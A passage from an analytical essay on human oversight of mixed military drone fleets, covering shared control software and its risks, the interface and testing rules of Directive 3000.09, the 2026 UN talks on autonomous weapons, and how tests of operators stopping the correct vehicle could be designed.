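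Supporters can answer that a standard need not cover everything. GAO says an open system needs open standards only at its key interfaces, such as those where parts are likely to change. For oversight, the list could be quite short: how to stop the vehicle, how to send it home, what its modes mean, which alarms need immediate action, and what it does when it loses contact. Manufacturers could change the radio, camera or navigation software every week without changing anything on this list, and a "stop" message works as well over fibre-optic cable as by radio.

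This seems right for most changes, but not all. A drone designed to fly without contact cannot receive a stop message, so its manufacturer would need an exception, and the operator would need to know about that exception before launch. An army might also have to accept a useful new drone that does not yet meet the standard. It could set a deadline for the manufacturer to comply and, until then, allow only crews who have trained on the drone to use it.

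A shared system also means that one failure can affect every unit that uses it, as when more than a dozen Navy drone boats that relied on Lattice idled during one exercise. An enemy who broke into a platform used by every unit could do far more damage. Officials told GAO that published interfaces may also help adversaries find vulnerabilities.

Suppose an army has 500 drones and can use one control program for all of them or five separate programs for 100 drones each. Each program has a 2% chance each year of developing a flaw that blocks the stop command on every drone using it.

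| In one year (invented) | One shared program | Five separate programs |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of drones affected | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that at least 100 are affected | 2% | 9.6% |
| Chance that all 500 are affected | 2% | About 3 in a billion |

The average is the same, but separate programs replace a rare disaster with smaller, more frequent failures. The last figure is correct only if the five programs fail independently, and that assumption is too optimistic because products from different companies may use the same autopilot, chips or open-source code. An army's systems can therefore be less diverse than its list of suppliers.

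Defenders of a shared program reply that an army has a limited number of people who can check software, and that these people would do better to examine one program thoroughly than five superficially. If the extra attention halved the risk, the average would fall to five drones a year. But there would still be a 1% chance of losing the stop command on the whole fleet, which a commander might reasonably consider worse than several smaller failures.

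Companies can follow a common standard without sharing software. If five companies each write their own program to carry out the same stop command, a programming error in one will not automatically appear in the others, although a flaw in the standard could still affect them all. Limiting the spread of programming errors is a strong reason to prefer a government-owned standard to one supplier's platform, even if the platform is ready sooner.

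An army that chooses a single platform anyway could keep a separate way to stop each vehicle, such as the manufacturer's own station. This would protect against some platform failures, but only if operators carried the spare stations and kept practising with them, which would undo part of the reduction in weight and training that made the platform attractive. A small independent stop transmitter would be easier to carry, but it would help only if the vehicles could receive its signal without relying on the platform's software.

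## What official rules require of operator interfaces, and whether mixed fleets are tested

A purchasing office can leave crews to cope with mismatched controls, but a weapon must meet rules about the people who will operate it. The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, which covers the design, testing, approval and use of weapons that perform some functions without an operator.

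In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September with no public sign of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

### Which weapons the directive covers

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A drone that only plans its own route does not meet this definition. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, though it may track them or time the shot.

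Both kinds fall under the directive, but unarmed vehicles do not, however autonomous they are. In the earlier example of three drones, the one searching the tree line and the one relaying radio traffic would be exempt unless they carried weapons. The same would apply to the drone boats in the 2025 accidents. The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, and gives wire-guided munitions as an example, so it may exclude many fibre-optic attack drones. One operator could therefore be supervising three vehicles when the directive covers only the armed one, even though the other two draw the operator's attention away from it.

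The Department of Defense requires the weapons its policy covers to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. A commander might exercise that judgment an hour before an attack, by choosing the area and the time limit. If the weapon can't finish the attack within those limits, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The department's ethical principles for AI, which apply to these weapons, also call for the ability to deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

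### Three requirements for the interface

The directive sets three requirements for the human-machine interface, meaning the displays and controls between an operator and a weapon. Two drones can each meet all three and still cause trouble for an operator who has both:

| Requirement | Each drone with its own trained crew | One operator with both drones |
|---|---|---|
| Trained operators can readily understand the interface, for example because it shows which actions are theirs and which are the system's | The crew knows what each mode does | Similar mode names have different effects |
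| The interface gives transparent feedback on the system's status | The station shows the drone's current mode | The operator has two screens to watch, or one shared screen with less detail |
| Operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off | The manual explains how to stop the drone | The same switch position has different effects |

The requirements are sensible but contain no numbers. A stop procedure can be clear and still take 25 seconds, which is too long if the drone will reach a village in 20. The directive also does not limit how many weapons, or how many different models, one person may supervise.

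The word "trained" provides some protection, because the services must certify that operators have learned a system's capabilities and procedures. An operator who borrows an unfamiliar drone from another unit would not meet that condition. In a 2022 report on these interfaces for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Ioana Puscas similarly argued that people control autonomous weapons through the interface, so their control depends on both its design and their training.

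### Approval, testing and retesting

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development, and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones. Before fielding, the officials must verify that the developers have demonstrated, with the actual interface and training, that operators can exercise appropriate judgement. A manufacturer's written description would not be enough. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but the waiver clause does not cover the three interface requirements.

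All the weapons the directive covers, including semi-autonomous ones, must go through realistic testing, whichever purchasing route the Pentagon uses. Any change after the first operational test must also be tested to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features. The Pentagon's test director decides how this works in practice. Testers must look for new "operating states", and may have to repeat the whole operational test if there is a change to the "state transition matrix", a table of which operating states a system can move to from each state.

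Suppose a drone can go from Patrol to Hold or Return, but cannot go directly from Return to Patrol. An update that allowed that direct change would alter the matrix, so testers would probably notice it. Now suppose a unit instead connects the drone to a new station whose "resume" button sends the Return command. The matrix stays the same, but an operator who presses "resume" to continue the patrol will send the drone home. Testers would find this problem only if they treated the station as part of the system.

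### Legal reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare it develops or acquires to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews, including when the Pentagon modifies a weapon the directive covers.

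A legal review could cover a mixed fleet, because a state could treat the use of several approved drones together in a new way as a new method of warfare. It is less clear that Article 36 requires this, and each state carries out its own reviews and seldom publishes them. Lawyers would also check whether the weapon can comply with the law, for example by distinguishing soldiers from civilians, so an interface that slows the operator by four seconds could easily pass.

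Such reviews may also be short. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to field counter-drone equipment faster. Legal reviews of those weapons should generally take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. That may be enough time for lawyers who already have good test results, but it is not enough to organise a new test with operators.

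### The UN talks in 2026

An international agreement could set a minimum standard for every country's weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans or restricts weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

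The experts agreed on a text on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgement to comply with international law. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the final version no longer mentions design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The negotiators also removed a requirement for a person to verify a target selected by AI before a strike, according to a Washington Post report relayed in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes that the United States had sought flexibility on human judgement.

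The lost references to design and explainability were probably the most relevant to interfaces. A duty to make weapons explainable would have given manufacturers a reason to tell operators why a drone had changed course. The remaining principle of human control could apply to a mixed fleet as readily as to a single drone, but it is too general for testers to measure compliance.

In November, a review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN secretary-general had wanted concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity, but the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding agreement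 was still possible. Given the experts' two-year timetable, no new international rule is likely to affect operator interfaces before late 2028.

### Approved parts in a new combination

Since the American rules mostly deal with one weapon at a time, there is an argument that they do not ensure oversight of a mixed fleet:

1. Officials approve a weapon after tests of a particular system with a particular interface.
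2. Units later combine approved systems and control stations in new ways.
3. A new combination can change what the operator sees and can do.
4. Approval of the parts therefore does not establish that an operator can oversee the combination.

The directive broadly supports the premise about approval, because the senior officials have to verify the interface of the specific weapon under review. But what counts as "the weapon" is open to interpretation. The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of a weapon system, which includes all the related equipment and personnel a weapon needs. Officials could therefore define an armed fleet and its common controller as one system and test them together, though the directive doesn't require them to.

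Units do combine systems in new ways, most obviously in Ukraine, where crews fly whatever drones arrive. American commanders have less freedom to do this, but they can expect more variety because the White House ordered agencies to change their purchasing to bring in advanced AI models from multiple vendors quickly.

There is better evidence that combining systems can change what an operator sees and can do. Examples include the optional controls in STANAG 4586 and the simplified battery display in the OFFSET trial. Combining systems can also slow the operator down. An operator who needs 14 seconds with one familiar screen could pass a 20-second test on each drone alone but fail it with all three stations, which took 23 seconds in the earlier time budget.

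So the conclusion follows, but it means only that nobody has established that oversight works. A new combination could even improve oversight, for example when a good common controller replaces three poor ones.

### Three replies

Retesting may already cover the problem. A Department of Defense directive requires monitoring for changes in a weapon's design or operational environment that call for more tests. For weapons that go through senior review, the monitoring must also cover changes in "use" that could contribute to a failure, and the directive's definition of failure includes "faulty human-machine interaction". A new controller should count as a change under these rules. They less clearly apply when a unit gives the same operator a second drone from another company, because the only change to the first drone is how much attention it gets.

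A mismatch that appears only after fielding will be hard to find without continuous monitoring. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of officials who worked on 10 of the Pentagon's AI projects. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and GAO was asking about a separate memo on responsible AI.

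The Pentagon can review the orchestrator itself, and the directive would usually require senior approval if the orchestrator lets armed drones select and attack targets without an operator. If the operator still selects every target, the drones remain semi-autonomous and don't need senior review. An orchestrator for unarmed drones would fall outside the directive. Even a thorough review would cover only the vehicles connected at the time, not a new model added six months later. The live tests in the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge will be a better answer to this argument if they include faults that the operators do not expect.

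**Exercises and commanders' limits can fill the gap.** This reply has the clearest support in the directive. Commanders must use these weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing, operator training and approval, so a commander could forbid an untested combination. Exercises are also a suitable place to test one, because the directive does not count them as fielding and so does not yet require the approvals that fielding needs. However, a commander can forbid an untested combination only if they know that nobody has tested it, and the directive does not require officials to list the combinations they did test, though adding such a list would take little effort.

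The counter-drone memo shows how the Pentagon may treat combinations of components when it is in a hurry. It directs officials to speed up approval by using earlier clearances of a component, configuration or use case, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This avoids duplicated work, but it could encourage officials to assume that two approved components are safe together. The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. ExecutiveGov says the bar applies to the same system and use case, whereas the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's version adds "configuration". Under that version, a new combination of components would not count as a repeat, so officials could review it without first showing a new risk. The wording may have changed since, because Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November,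 according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

### What a test of a mixed fleet would measure

The most useful measure is how long an operator takes to stop the correct vehicle after an unexpected fault. The clock should start when the fault begins, not when the operator notices it, and stop when the vehicle has halted or turned away. Testers would also need to record:

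- the share of operators who stop the vehicle before a deadline;
- how often the first command goes to the wrong vehicle or has an effect the operator did not intend;
- whether operators can predict what each vehicle will do if it loses its link;
- whether both stations agree on who is in control after a handover;
- whether false alarms from one company's drone slow the response to another's.

The same operators should do comparable missions with a mixed fleet and with a fleet from a single manufacturer, in varied order. Otherwise, testers could not tell whether a slow response came from the mix of products or from the number of vehicles.

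The number of operators matters as much as the choice of measures. Suppose an army wants 95% confidence that at least 95% of its operators would stop the correct vehicle in time. If each operator faces one surprise fault and nobody fails, the army needs the smallest whole number n for which

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

If 59 operators took part and all succeeded, the army could be 95% confident that the true success rate was above 95%. If only 10 took part and all succeeded, it could be 95% confident only that the rate was above about 74%.

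No army could test every combination this way. The force in the earlier example, with four kinds of station and five kinds of aircraft, could form 40 fleets, each with one station and three aircraft models. If every product had two software versions in service, there would be 640 combinations, and testing each with 59 new operators would take nearly 38,000 people. Computers could check all 640 for missing or misinterpreted commands, and the directive already calls for automated tools when testers recheck software. Operators could then test the few combinations that units use most or that look most dangerous.

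The Pentagon has organisations that could test mixed fleets. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a central office for uncrewed systems that handles development testing and a joint task force that handles operational testing, training and deployment. They may already test mixed fleets without publishing the results. The updated directive could require such tests. The White House memorandum calls for testing to assure that AI systems are interoperable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to human oversight. If the updated directive applied that definition to everything one operator supervises, it would cover the unarmed drones as well.
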